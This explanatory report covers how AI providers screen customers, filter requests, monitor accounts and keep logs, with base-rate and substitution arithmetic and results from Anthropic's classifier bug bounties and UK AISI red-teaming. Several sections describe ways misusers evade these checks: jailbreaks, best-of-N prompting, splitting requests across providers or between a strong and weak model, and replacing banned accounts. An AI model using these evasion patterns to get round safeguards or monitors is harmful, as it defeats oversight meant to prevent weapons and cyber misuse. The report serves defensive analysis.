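# How far AI providers can control who uses their services and for what

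## The controls a provider has and the access routes they cover

Most people who use a powerful AI model never hold a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that a company owns or rents. A company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is called a provider. Because each request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can turn customers away, block particular requests and keep records. Developers rely on these powers to keep people from using their models for purposes such as cyberattacks or work on biological weapons.

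How far a provider's powers reach depends on the access route, the way a user gets to the model. People may use a consumer app such as ChatGPT. A software company is more likely to use an application programming interface (API), which lets its own programs send requests directly. Businesses can also rent models through a cloud platform such as Amazon's. Some users go through a reseller, a third party that holds the account and passes requests along, with or without the provider's permission. Some developers publish the model itself. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used.

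### From GPT-2 to structured access

The idea that a developer could govern use by keeping possession of the model is fairly recent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a single mind-like agent. He wrote mainly about the form advanced AI would take, rather than about vetting customers, but he listed the risk that such services could empower bad actors.

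OpenAI faced a practical version of that risk the same year with GPT-2, a model that writes text. According to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), the company trained the model in several sizes and at first published only the smaller ones because it believed they would write less convincing fake news. This control was crude because the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone who downloaded one could retrain it. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and let approved customers use it through an API and a web page. It did this for commercial reasons and also because it worried about mass-produced disinformation.

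Shevlane named the newer arrangement structured access, meaning a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, designed to stop the user from doing harm with the system or getting round its limits by modifying or reproducing it. His argument starts from the fact that a model is both a file, which people can copy and share, and a tool, when run on the right computer. Publishing the file gives away both. Publishing part of it doesn't help much, because no partial release permits only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive outputs. Users could get no text from it unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer that hosts the model can let people use the tool without handing over the file, and can later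 withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

Hosting was meant to keep a model's use controllable after release. Customers could still copy a hosted model by training a new one on its outputs, which is called distillation, and Shevlane suggested quotas on requests as a partial check. He also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with commercial interests. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that free copies let each user use the technology but give them no say over how others use it. Outside rule-setting could spread that power, but the retention and access rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon apply in 2026 are still largely company policies.

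### One request, from sign-up to stored record

If someone signs up for a provider's API and asks about a weakness in a particular company's software, the provider can apply four controls to that request.

In identity screening, the provider checks who the customer is at sign-up, and sometimes again later. Banks call this "know your customer" (KYC). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, uses the banks as a model. It suggests that a developer could ask for government-issued identification, compare the name with lists of known terrorists, search for the name in the news and look through the person's past requests. The applicant might also have to submit a statement of intended use, much as universities make researchers submit risky experiments for approval.

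Such checks make tiered access possible, in which only customers who have passed stricter checks get the stronger or less restricted capabilities. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A developer can put the unrestricted version behind a separate, secured connection, or it can give everyone the same model and require permission only for requests that involve the dangerous capability, so other customers are unaffected. They describe tiered access as an emerging practice with many options untried. Anthropic already sells something close to the separate-version design. Its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially in cybersecurity and biology, and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

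The question about the software weakness then goes through a request filter, a program that checks a request or response and can block, reroute or flag it. The kind that needs the least computing power is a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). A separate language model trained to score harm needs more computing power and responds more slowly, but can detect subtler cases. Human reviewers are slowest, though they may be harder to fool with a jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Shah and colleagues recommend combining these methods, since they tend to fail on different requests, and note that a small model can screen everything and pass doubtful cases to a larger one. When a filter detects possible misuse, the provider can end the conversation, insert an instruction that steers the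 model towards refusing, or send the request to a weaker model. A stricter filter catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests.

With account-level monitoring, a provider judges the whole pattern of activity on an account, or on several linked accounts, instead of one request at a time. This is meant to catch misuse spread across requests that look ordinary on their own. For example, a user might ask about a software weakness, which a filter will probably allow, and later, in a new conversation, ask about remote access and which security tools can detect it. OpenAI gave almost exactly this example, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports. The provider can draw on the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations and what it knows of the person's background. Shah and colleagues add signals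 that banks already watch, such as network addresses in high-risk countries, a sudden jump in volume or a change in who owns the account. Some attacks are hard to recognise from a single request. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, which Anthropic cites, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through.

The last control is the usage log, the stored record of requests, responses, times, payment details and network addresses. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, including prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to protect its services or third parties. Providers use logs to monitor activity across requests, and investigators ask for them once harm has come to light. Thirty days is long enough to notice someone probing a filter, but if a victim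 discovers a break-in after six weeks, the provider may have deleted the relevant conversations unless something had already flagged them.

### Identity, request and use

Discussions of these controls often conflate three questions: who the user is, what the user is asking, and what the user does with the answer. A passport scan can establish, at most, who opened the account. It does not show whether a verified security consultant is testing a client's network or breaking into a stranger's. A request filter checks the wording of the request, which can be the same in both cases.

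Providers mostly cannot see what users do with a model's answers. A user may run the code on another machine or send the persuasive letter from an ordinary mail program, and the provider gets no record of it. The comparison with banks is weakest here, because a bank records the suspicious payment itself, while the harmful act that follows an AI response usually takes place outside the provider's systems. Providers can try to fill this gap by asking customers to state their intended use in advance. Shah and colleagues propose also checking whether a customer's later requests fit the statement, which should expose careless liars more readily than careful ones. Providers can see more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task step by step, because the result of each step returns to the model as new input, but they still see only the part of the work that goes through their model.

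### What the provider sees on each route

The four controls work together only when one company runs the model, knows the customer and keeps the record, and most access routes don't meet all three conditions.

| Access route | Whom the provider can identify | Can it filter single requests? | Who holds the content afterwards | What the provider can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The account holder | Yes | The provider | The account |
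| Direct API | The developer or business, seldom its end users | Yes | The provider, commonly for up to 30 days | The customer's account |
| API with zero data retention | The same business, after an approval process | Yes, one interaction at a time | The customer, if anyone | The customer's account, or the contract terms for a given model |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company knows the customer; the model's developer may not | Yes | The cloud company, under rules that differ by model | The cloud company can suspend the customer |
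| Reseller | The reseller | Yes | The provider, with many people's requests under one account | The reseller's account |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Nobody | No | The user | Nothing, once the files are out |

Consumer apps let the provider see the most content. Anthropic retains what people type and receive on its Free, Pro and Max plans, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that OpenAI never offered zero data retention on its consumer tiers. But the provider may not have verified who holds a free account. With a direct API, nearly the reverse is true. The provider may know the business quite well, but the business may be running a product for thousands of people the provider has never met. In the GPT-3 period, OpenAI dealt with this partly by requiring approval for applications. A chatbot that answered only mathematics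 questions would probably be approved, while an open-ended one would not. Shevlane noted that OpenAI could in theory monitor incoming prompts to check whether an application still did what its developer had promised.

Zero data retention is a contract under which the provider does not keep a customer's requests and responses. Hospitals, banks and law firms have obvious reasons to want one. OpenAI grants it only to customers it has approved, and makes them responsible for ensuring their own users follow its policies. Filters still run, and OpenAI still keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which US law obliges it to report. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious risks become visible only over several.

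The two companies answered this problem differently in 2026. By default, Anthropic no longer allows zero retention for what it calls Covered Models, models whose capabilities it considers substantially more advanced and riskier if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days' retention on every platform. In a risk report quoted by Channel Insider, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be "unpopular with customers", and it has since offered eligible businesses a temporary exemption for internal use of the Fable models. The scheme that replaces this exemption will let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

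OpenAI tried to detect patterns across related interactions while keeping its zero-retention contracts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the company was testing an automated way to do this, called Private Safety Processing, with early customers. The content sits on the customer's own infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, but no text. The alert may well be enough to justify suspending an account, but it is a poor basis for an investigation because the customer, who may be the one under suspicion, decides whether to share the underlying conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model, with written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe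 risks. Its staff may then read flagged content from that model.

A cloud platform divides the provider's role between two companies. On Bedrock, the model-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS runs other developers' models in accounts that those developers cannot enter. Anthropic's knowledge of how its models are used there depends on what AWS shares, which changed twice within five months. At the start of June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stored no requests or responses and shared at most statistics from its classifiers. Fable 5 then became available on a new condition. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers had to let AWS share their requests and responses with Anthropic, to be kept for up to 30 days. However, if a safety classifier declined a request and the customer had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead, Anthropic did not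 receive that answer.

By October AWS was holding the records itself, according to the later text of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for its European cloud. AWS retains all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, alone conducts any human review of what the classifiers flag, and does not share the retained content with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models it keeps only flagged traffic, so it loses requests that look harmless individually but belong to a larger pattern. Someone who split a misuse campaign between Anthropic's own API and Bedrock would leave part of the record with each company, and neither would see the whole unless they shared information.

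Resold access hides the user more thoroughly. Requests still pass through the provider's filters, but they arrive under the reseller's name and payment details, and account-level monitoring is harder because one account carries many people's requests. Cutting off the reseller cuts off all of its customers, including innocent ones, and the provider doesn't learn where any of them go next.

When someone runs a downloaded open-weight model, no request reaches the developer. Shevlane reviewed technical substitutes for provider control, including licence keys, encrypted weights and models built to break if retrained, and judged them an uphill struggle on hardware that the user controls. Anyone with the files can remove the safeguards by further training. They can also put the model online as a provider, with whatever screening they choose, or none. If they do so in a country whose authorities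 will not help another country restrict or investigate the users, the result is an adversary-hosted provider. Its operator could see and stop everything in the table's first row, but has no obligation to anyone abroad to do so.

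## What simple models predict about large user numbers and substitution

Even a provider that sees every request has to find a few malicious users among a very large number of harmless ones, and anyone it turns away can try another service. Simple arithmetic gives a rough sense of how much control the provider loses to each of these problems. Nearly all the inputs below are assumptions, apart from the size of OpenAI's audience, so no single result is very reliable, and how the results change with the inputs is more informative.

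### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Take a check that sorts users into suspicious and unsuspicious ones. The base rate, b, is the share of users who are in fact malicious. The detection rate, d, is the share of malicious users that the check flags, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent users it flags by mistake. Among N users it flags N × b × d malicious people and N × (1 − b) × f innocent ones. Divide the number of malicious people it flags by the number of all the people it flags, and N cancels out:

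share of flagged users who are malicious = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, and the results tend to surprise people. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

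OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a million is malicious, that is 1,200 people. A check that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones would flag about 1,190 malicious users and 1.2 million innocent ones each week, so about one flag in a thousand would be correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per flagged user, a week's flags would take about 200,000 hours to review, or the full-time work of 5,000 people.

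Raising the detection rate would hardly help, since even a perfect rate would flag only 12 more malicious users. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million. Axelsson reached a similar conclusion for a small computer network. He assumed a million log records and two break-ins a day, with each break-in leaving traces in ten records. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of alarms would be real if the system caught every trace, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% would be real. He doubted that detectors could achieve a rate of one in 100,000 and still catch half of the intrusions. He expected the security officer on duty to learn quite quickly to ignore the alarm.

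The real false positive rate may well be higher than the assumed 0.1%. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports a rate of about 10.6% for Mistral Large, a general-purpose model used as a detector. Summary scores can also obscure a high false positive rate. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic test of how well language models spot malicious employees, two models had the same overall score but false positive rates of 2.1% and 81.3%.

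The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether f is a rate per user or per request. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests, and its errors are independent, an innocent user who sends 100 requests a week has about a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once that week. With 1.2 billion such users, the filter would flag roughly 114 million innocent people a week.

A less strict check would flag fewer innocent people but miss more malicious ones. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They preferred to have analysts sort through the extra alerts rather than make the detector less strict. That is reasonable for a company with a security team and one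 network to watch, but a provider with a billion users would need the 5,000 reviewers to do the same.

The formula leaves out what happens after a flag. If the model only declines one question, 1.2 million mistaken refusals a week among 1.2 billion people may be tolerable. Closing accounts or reporting people to the police on the same evidence would be much harder to defend. Human review also means that somebody reads the conversations of people who did nothing wrong. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), on programmes that searched personal data for signs of terrorism, warned that even well-managed programmes were likely to produce significant numbers of false positives, which could invade the privacy of law-abiding people.

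The base rate of one in a million is also a guess, and the check itself can change it. If strict checks deter malicious users, b falls and a larger share of the remaining flags is wrong, even though the provider is safer. Reviewers can therefore use the share of correct flags to judge how much to trust a flag, but it is a poor measure of how much misuse the provider prevents.

### How a provider can improve the odds

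One way is to watch fewer people, on a service where misuse matters more. Suppose 100,000 screened users have access to a restricted service and ten of them are malicious. With the same detection and false positive rates, the check flags all or nearly all ten, along with about 100 innocent users. About 9% of flags are now correct, and reviewing them all takes about 18 hours. Accuracy improves only because we assume that one user in 10,000 is malicious, rather than one in a million. That might be realistic if malicious users seek out the specialised service, but identity screening could also drive many of them away. Either way, there is less to review because there are fewer innocent users to flag.

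A 9% hit rate still leaves reviewers with ten innocent people for each malicious one, and a less accurate check would do much worse. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the use of lie detectors to find spies among employees. If at most one employee in 1,000 is a major security risk, the polygraph would flag at least hundreds of innocent people for each spy it caught, even on optimistic estimates of its accuracy, according to an appendix on the National Academies site. The test results would not distinguish the spies from the innocent people.

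A provider can also run a second check on the users flagged by the first. Suppose it detects 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. In the OpenAI example, this would leave 12,000 of the 1.2 million wrongly flagged innocent users, along with about 1,180 malicious ones. About 9% of flags are again correct, but review time falls from 200,000 hours a week to about 2,200. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to the word "pathogen", a microbiologist will set off both, and the second adds very little. This is another reason for Shah and colleagues' advice to combine filters that fail on different requests.

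Evidence can also build up over time. The odds that a random user is malicious start at one to a million, and a flag multiplies them by d / f, which is 990 for the check in the OpenAI example. After one flag, the odds are about one to a thousand. A second flag a week later, if independent of the first, makes them roughly even. But the flags may again not be independent, since someone who studies malware for work may look suspicious every week for the same innocent reason.

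Waiting for more evidence gives a malicious user more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the choice of how long to wait as an optimisation problem. Acting on every signal means responding to many false alarms, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The exact solution is hard to apply in many settings, so the paper also gives a simpler rule. In simulations, this rule outperformed other common policies, including "m-strike" policies, which wait for a set number of signals.

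### Redwood Research's separate biology service

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written by the AI safety organization Redwood Research when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models, combines most of these ideas in one proposal. It assumes that models will probably remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, so it suggests that a provider could rely on catching a person at some point during a long series of requests, rather than on the model refusing every dangerous one.

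The provider would first remove biology data, particularly on synthetic biology and virology, from the training of its general model, and check that the model is weak in the subject. Users who need biology would get a separate endpoint, an address to which their programs send requests, with a version of the model further trained on the missing data. They would have to submit something like a passport, which would make it harder to hold several accounts and easier to prosecute misuse. The price might be five times higher, both to pay for monitoring and to discourage people from using the endpoint when they don't need it.

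Several different AI monitors would then look for signs of bioterrorism or attempted jailbreaking. Some might see only the question or only the answer, and others a version with parts missing or reworded. This makes their job harder, but it also makes it harder to fool them all with one request. Biology experts would review the most suspicious requests. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the provider would ban the user permanently and refer the case to the FBI. The provider would also permanently ban anyone who attempted a jailbreak, so attackers couldn't practise on the live service.

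In a worked example from Redwood Research, a provider can afford to have people review 0.1% of requests, and its monitors pick out a given harmful request only 5% of the time. An attacker who needs 100 requests has a 0.95^100 chance of escaping notice, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches about 99.4% of such attackers before they finish.

This result is much more hopeful than the one for 1.2 billion users, but reviewers still have to check the flagged requests. If each of the 100,000 users in the restricted-service example sends 100 requests, reviewers receive about 10,000 innocent requests and, if they ban each attacker immediately, about ten harmful ones. Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, as in the OpenAI example. At ten minutes per flag, the review takes nearly 1,700 hours, which is affordable for an expensive service with 100,000 customers. Redwood Research accepts a very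 low share of correct flags in exchange for several chances to catch each attacker.

The 99.4% figure holds only if each request is an independent chance of detection. If one attacker in five has a wording that the monitors never notice, the provider can catch at most 80% of attackers, however many requests they send. Redwood Research acknowledges that the scheme fails against someone who can consistently get past both the model and the monitors. It suggests testing for this by having teams of biologists and AI specialists try, say, 50 varied bioterrorism requests. The system would pass only if the teams were very likely to get caught. They could practise beforehand on a copy of the system built from open-weight models.

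The number of requests an attacker needs matters even more. With the same 5% monitors, the provider catches about 79% of people who need 30 requests, 40% of those who need ten and 5% of those who need one. Redwood Research assumed that a bioweapon would take at least hundreds of requests, because amateurs would need many hours of advice, but it said that it was not an expert on biosecurity and that its conclusion could depend on this assumption. A model that gave a few exceptionally good answers would undermine the calculation.

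Having many attackers is also a problem, because with 200 of them at least one would probably succeed. Redwood Research proposes shutting down the endpoint or greatly strengthening the checks once more than three FBI investigations are open. This limits the number of attempts only if the provider notices the early ones.

The proposal for cybercrime is looser. A provider can't easily remove hacking skills from a model that writes code, so it has to monitor requests on its main service, where it may not be able to demand identity documents. Redwood Research thinks this may be acceptable because AI would mostly make hacking cheaper for people who already do it. Keeping harmful requests below 100,000 might be enough to hold the damage under $100 million, so the provider can miss many harmful requests. It could require identity checks later if its estimate of the damage rose too high. The main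 service has more users, however, so monitoring it would produce more false flags, and Redwood Research suggests that people might review only the most suspicious 0.01% of requests.

### When blocked users go elsewhere

Redwood Research says its measures do nothing about open-weight models. Someone the biology service rejects could download one, and so could a student it suspended by mistake. The value of a control therefore depends partly on what else is available.

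Call the harm that would occur without the control H. The control blocks a share a of the malicious users, a share s of the blocked switch to something else, and the substitute is r times as useful to them as the original. The harm that remains is (1 − a) × H from the people the control misses, plus a × s × r × H from those who switch. Subtract both from H:

harm averted = a × H × (1 − s × r)

If a control blocks 90% of malicious users and 80% of the blocked users switch to a tool half as useful, it averts 54% of the harm. If that tool is 90% as useful, the control averts only 25%. The table gives the share of harm averted for other switching rates and levels of usefulness, with a, the share of malicious users blocked, held at 0.9.

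| Share of blocked users who switch (s) | Substitute 10% as useful | 50% as useful | 90% as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| 40% | 86% | 72% | 58% |
| 80% | 83% | 54% | 25% |
| 100% | 81% | 45% | 9% |

Once good substitutes exist, stronger filters avert little additional harm. In the case where the provider averts 25% of the harm, blocking 99% of malicious users instead of 90% raises that figure only to 28%. If the provider still blocks 90% but the share of blocked users who switch to a substitute falls from 80% to 40%, the figure rises to 58%. A single provider, however, has few ways to reduce switching.

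The value of r depends on the task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses a measure of misuse that fits the formula. It compares a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that answers them, and counts only the strong model's extra contribution as "misuse uplift". If the weak model can already write a convincing scam email, r is close to one, and keeping scammers from using the strong model does little to prevent scams. If a task is too hard for the weak model, r is close to zero. An average r for all misuse would hide this difference, and any value goes out of date as competing and downloadable models improve.

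The same paper describes a user who combines the two models. The strong model answers a set of innocent-looking questions, and the weak one does the part that the strong one would refuse. The provider never blocks such a user, so it may overestimate a. The combination may also be more useful than either model alone.

Another assumption in the formula is that the people a control blocks would have done as much harm, on average, as the people it misses. This probably overstates the harm averted, because skilled attackers are more likely to get round a filter. If the 10% who get through would have caused half of all the harm, the control can reduce only the other half. In the case where 80% of those blocked switch to a tool half as useful, the harm averted then drops from 54% to 30%.

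A blocked user may also end up better off. A slightly weaker model that never refuses could save enough time to be more useful for the harmful task, which would put r above one. If nearly all blocked users switched to it, the control would increase the harm.

The formula leaves out two other effects that work in the provider's favour. It holds H fixed, so it doesn't count it as a success when people never try because they'd have to show a passport. It also ignores delay. A burglar who needs three extra months to find another tool counts the same as one who switches in an afternoon, even if the owner changes the locks during those months.

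### The cost of replacing a banned account

A banned user may not need a substitute at all. If they can open another account, they get the same model back, and r is one. What holds them back is the cost of the new account, spread over the requests they can make before the provider closes it. If an account costs C and serves n requests, then

added cost per request = C / n

C covers the phone number, payment details, any identity documents and the user's time. Suppose it comes to $50. If an account lasts for 10,000 requests, that adds half a cent to each one, which hardly anyone would notice. If the provider closes it after 20 requests, the added cost is $2.50 each. Redwood Research's monitors, with a 5% chance of catching each harmful request, would allow 20 requests on average if reviewers acted at once. If the reviewers were slow enough for the user to make another 500, the added cost would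 fall to about ten cents per request, so slow review can undo much of what good detection achieves.

Whether $2.50 per request matters depends on the user. Someone who needs 100 requests for a biological weapon would lose about five accounts, and the $250 cost would not stop them. The identity check is useful against that person because it can connect the new account to the old one or lead the police to a name. A criminal who needs 100,000 requests would pay $250,000 but could still make a profit. Redwood Research's figures for cybercrime imply about $1,000 of damage per request, and although criminals don't pocket all the damage they cause, a small fraction of it would cover the accounts.

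Stricter identity screening raises C, and faster detection lowers n. Doubling C has the same effect on the cost per request as halving n, so a provider can choose whichever is cheaper. The formula leaves out economies of scale. A supplier who opens accounts in bulk may pay far less than $50 for each, and a reseller can spread the loss of an account over many customers, most of them perhaps innocent. Real account networks do both, so $50 may be far from the market price. But one ban can expose a whole group of linked accounts, which makes the ban more expensive for the network than the formula suggests.

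*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures a ban by the time a user loses to it, which brings deterrence and delay back into the analysis. The paper proposes paying a red team, people who attack a system in order to test it, to get harmful requests past a provider's safeguards. Instead of banning the testers, the provider would tell them when it would have done so and add hours to their score. A separate team would work out how many hours to add by trying to get round the identity checks.

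Their model then calculates risk as the number of attempts a year, times the damage from a successful one, times the average chance of success. The chance of success rises with the time someone spends, and people differ in how much time they will spend. Safeguards don't make each answer less useful, but they make the person wait longer for it. An amateur who needs 300 answers and can use ten a day would take 30 days with an unguarded model. If jailbreaks and replacement accounts took up another 60 days, the amateur would have all 300 answers on day 90. If 40% of would-be attackers would keep going for 30 days but only 10% for 90, the safeguards would stop three quarters of the people who would otherwise have got all the answers, although each of them could have succeeded with more patience.

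Clymer and colleagues attribute to the assistant only the risk beyond a baseline in which the company hadn't released it. If attackers could get similar help from a competitor, the provider's experts would have to include that help in the baseline. Otherwise, they would blame the assistant for harm that would have happened anyway. The model also fixes the number of attempts, so it accounts for people who are deterred partway through an attempt but not for those who are deterred from starting.

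The model also estimates how quickly a provider must respond when safeguards fail. In one simulation, a jailbreak that works on every request becomes public and the safeguards stop working entirely. With the example settings, the yearly risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers need time to use the advice. A provider that promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they leave open what a provider should do about attacks that take only days.

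## Controlled tests of filters on single requests

### How a provider builds and runs a filter

A request filter starts as a written policy. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that permit some topics and forbid others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which a model may explain high-school chemistry or list common medicines but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals, purify them or scale up their production. The list of permitted topics keeps the filter from refusing ordinary chemistry.

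The developers then have a language model without safety training write example requests and answers for every category in the policy. They create variations by translating the examples, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add harmless conversations from contractors. They use all of this to retrain a language model as a classifier that scores how likely a text is to be harmful.

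Sharma and colleagues used two classifiers. One reads the request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each word or piece of a word, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that likelihood passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the filter partly fails when it detects harm late.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for the two classifiers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on wrongly refused harmless requests. On one collection of everyday conversations, for example, the filter could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point. The detection rate therefore depended on how many wrongful refusals they were willing to tolerate. What to do with a request that scores above a threshold is a separate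 decision.

### Anthropic's first study

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering outsiders prizes of up to $15,000 for breaking it. About 183 people actively took part over two months. They were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate the participants' total effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

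None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's counted as a success. Nine reports got past six questions on that measure. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a mistake in the installation that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

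The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's consumer service, too much for a commercial product. The study's better-known figures, 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals and 23.7% more computing, come from a later version that used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that version with automatically generated attacks, and it cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The extra refusals come from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where 0.38 points is about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the increase was not statistically significant. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic.

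So the thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate come from tests of different systems. A public demonstration in February 2025 partly made up for this. Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week.

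### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's second study, starts from weaknesses that further testing had found in the first filter. That filter checked requests and answers separately, but some answers look harmful only when read with the request. The new filter uses an "exchange classifier", which checks the two together. This made the filter harder to bypass but increased the computation it needed by half.

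To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter check in front of the exchange classifier. In the final design this is a probe, which reuses the guarded model's activations. In the study's example, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or word-piece, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier, and the system then decides on a weighted average of the two scores. False alarms from the probe do little harm, because a flagged exchange only goes to a second check, which the user doesn't notice. The probe and the classifier also tended to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers did.

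The study counts a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
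| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The best-supported of these results is that filters now need much less computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the model's own computing, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. That is low enough for a provider to filter everything.

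In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the final system refused about a third less live traffic than the earlier one, 0.05% compared with 0.073%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic's summary reports a larger drop of 87% because it uses a starting figure of 0.38% from the 2025 sample.

The evidence on robustness is even weaker because the counts are so small. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 system's failure rate, they would be expected to find between three and four, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result is no evidence that the final system improves on the two intermediate designs. It is probably better than the 2025 system, but we can't tell by how much from these counts. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system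 in an estimated 1,736 hours. They found none for the preceding design either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort.

An attacker who gets past the filters may also get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two successful attack styles on a set of hard science questions unrelated to weapons. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of them correctly, but only 32% and 49% under the two attacks. In the substitution formula, a jailbroken model is therefore a less useful substitute. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

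### Outside tests of deployed safeguards

By December 2025, the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had found a way past every system it had tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. However, the time the team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next, about a 40-fold increase.

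*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of that red team, gives separate figures for biological misuse, which took about five hours to unlock, and other harmful content, which took about ten minutes. The difference presumably reflects where companies have put their effort. Capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance, so being more capable made a model hardly any safer. AISI reports that joint biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which the companies could then work on. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

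Anthropic's totals of thousands of hours include the time of every participant, even the many who failed, while AISI's six hours is the time one success took. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's 2026 system needed 30 hours, which is a closer comparison. AISI's figures also come from professional specialists. An amateur would need longer, or almost no time if someone had published the result.

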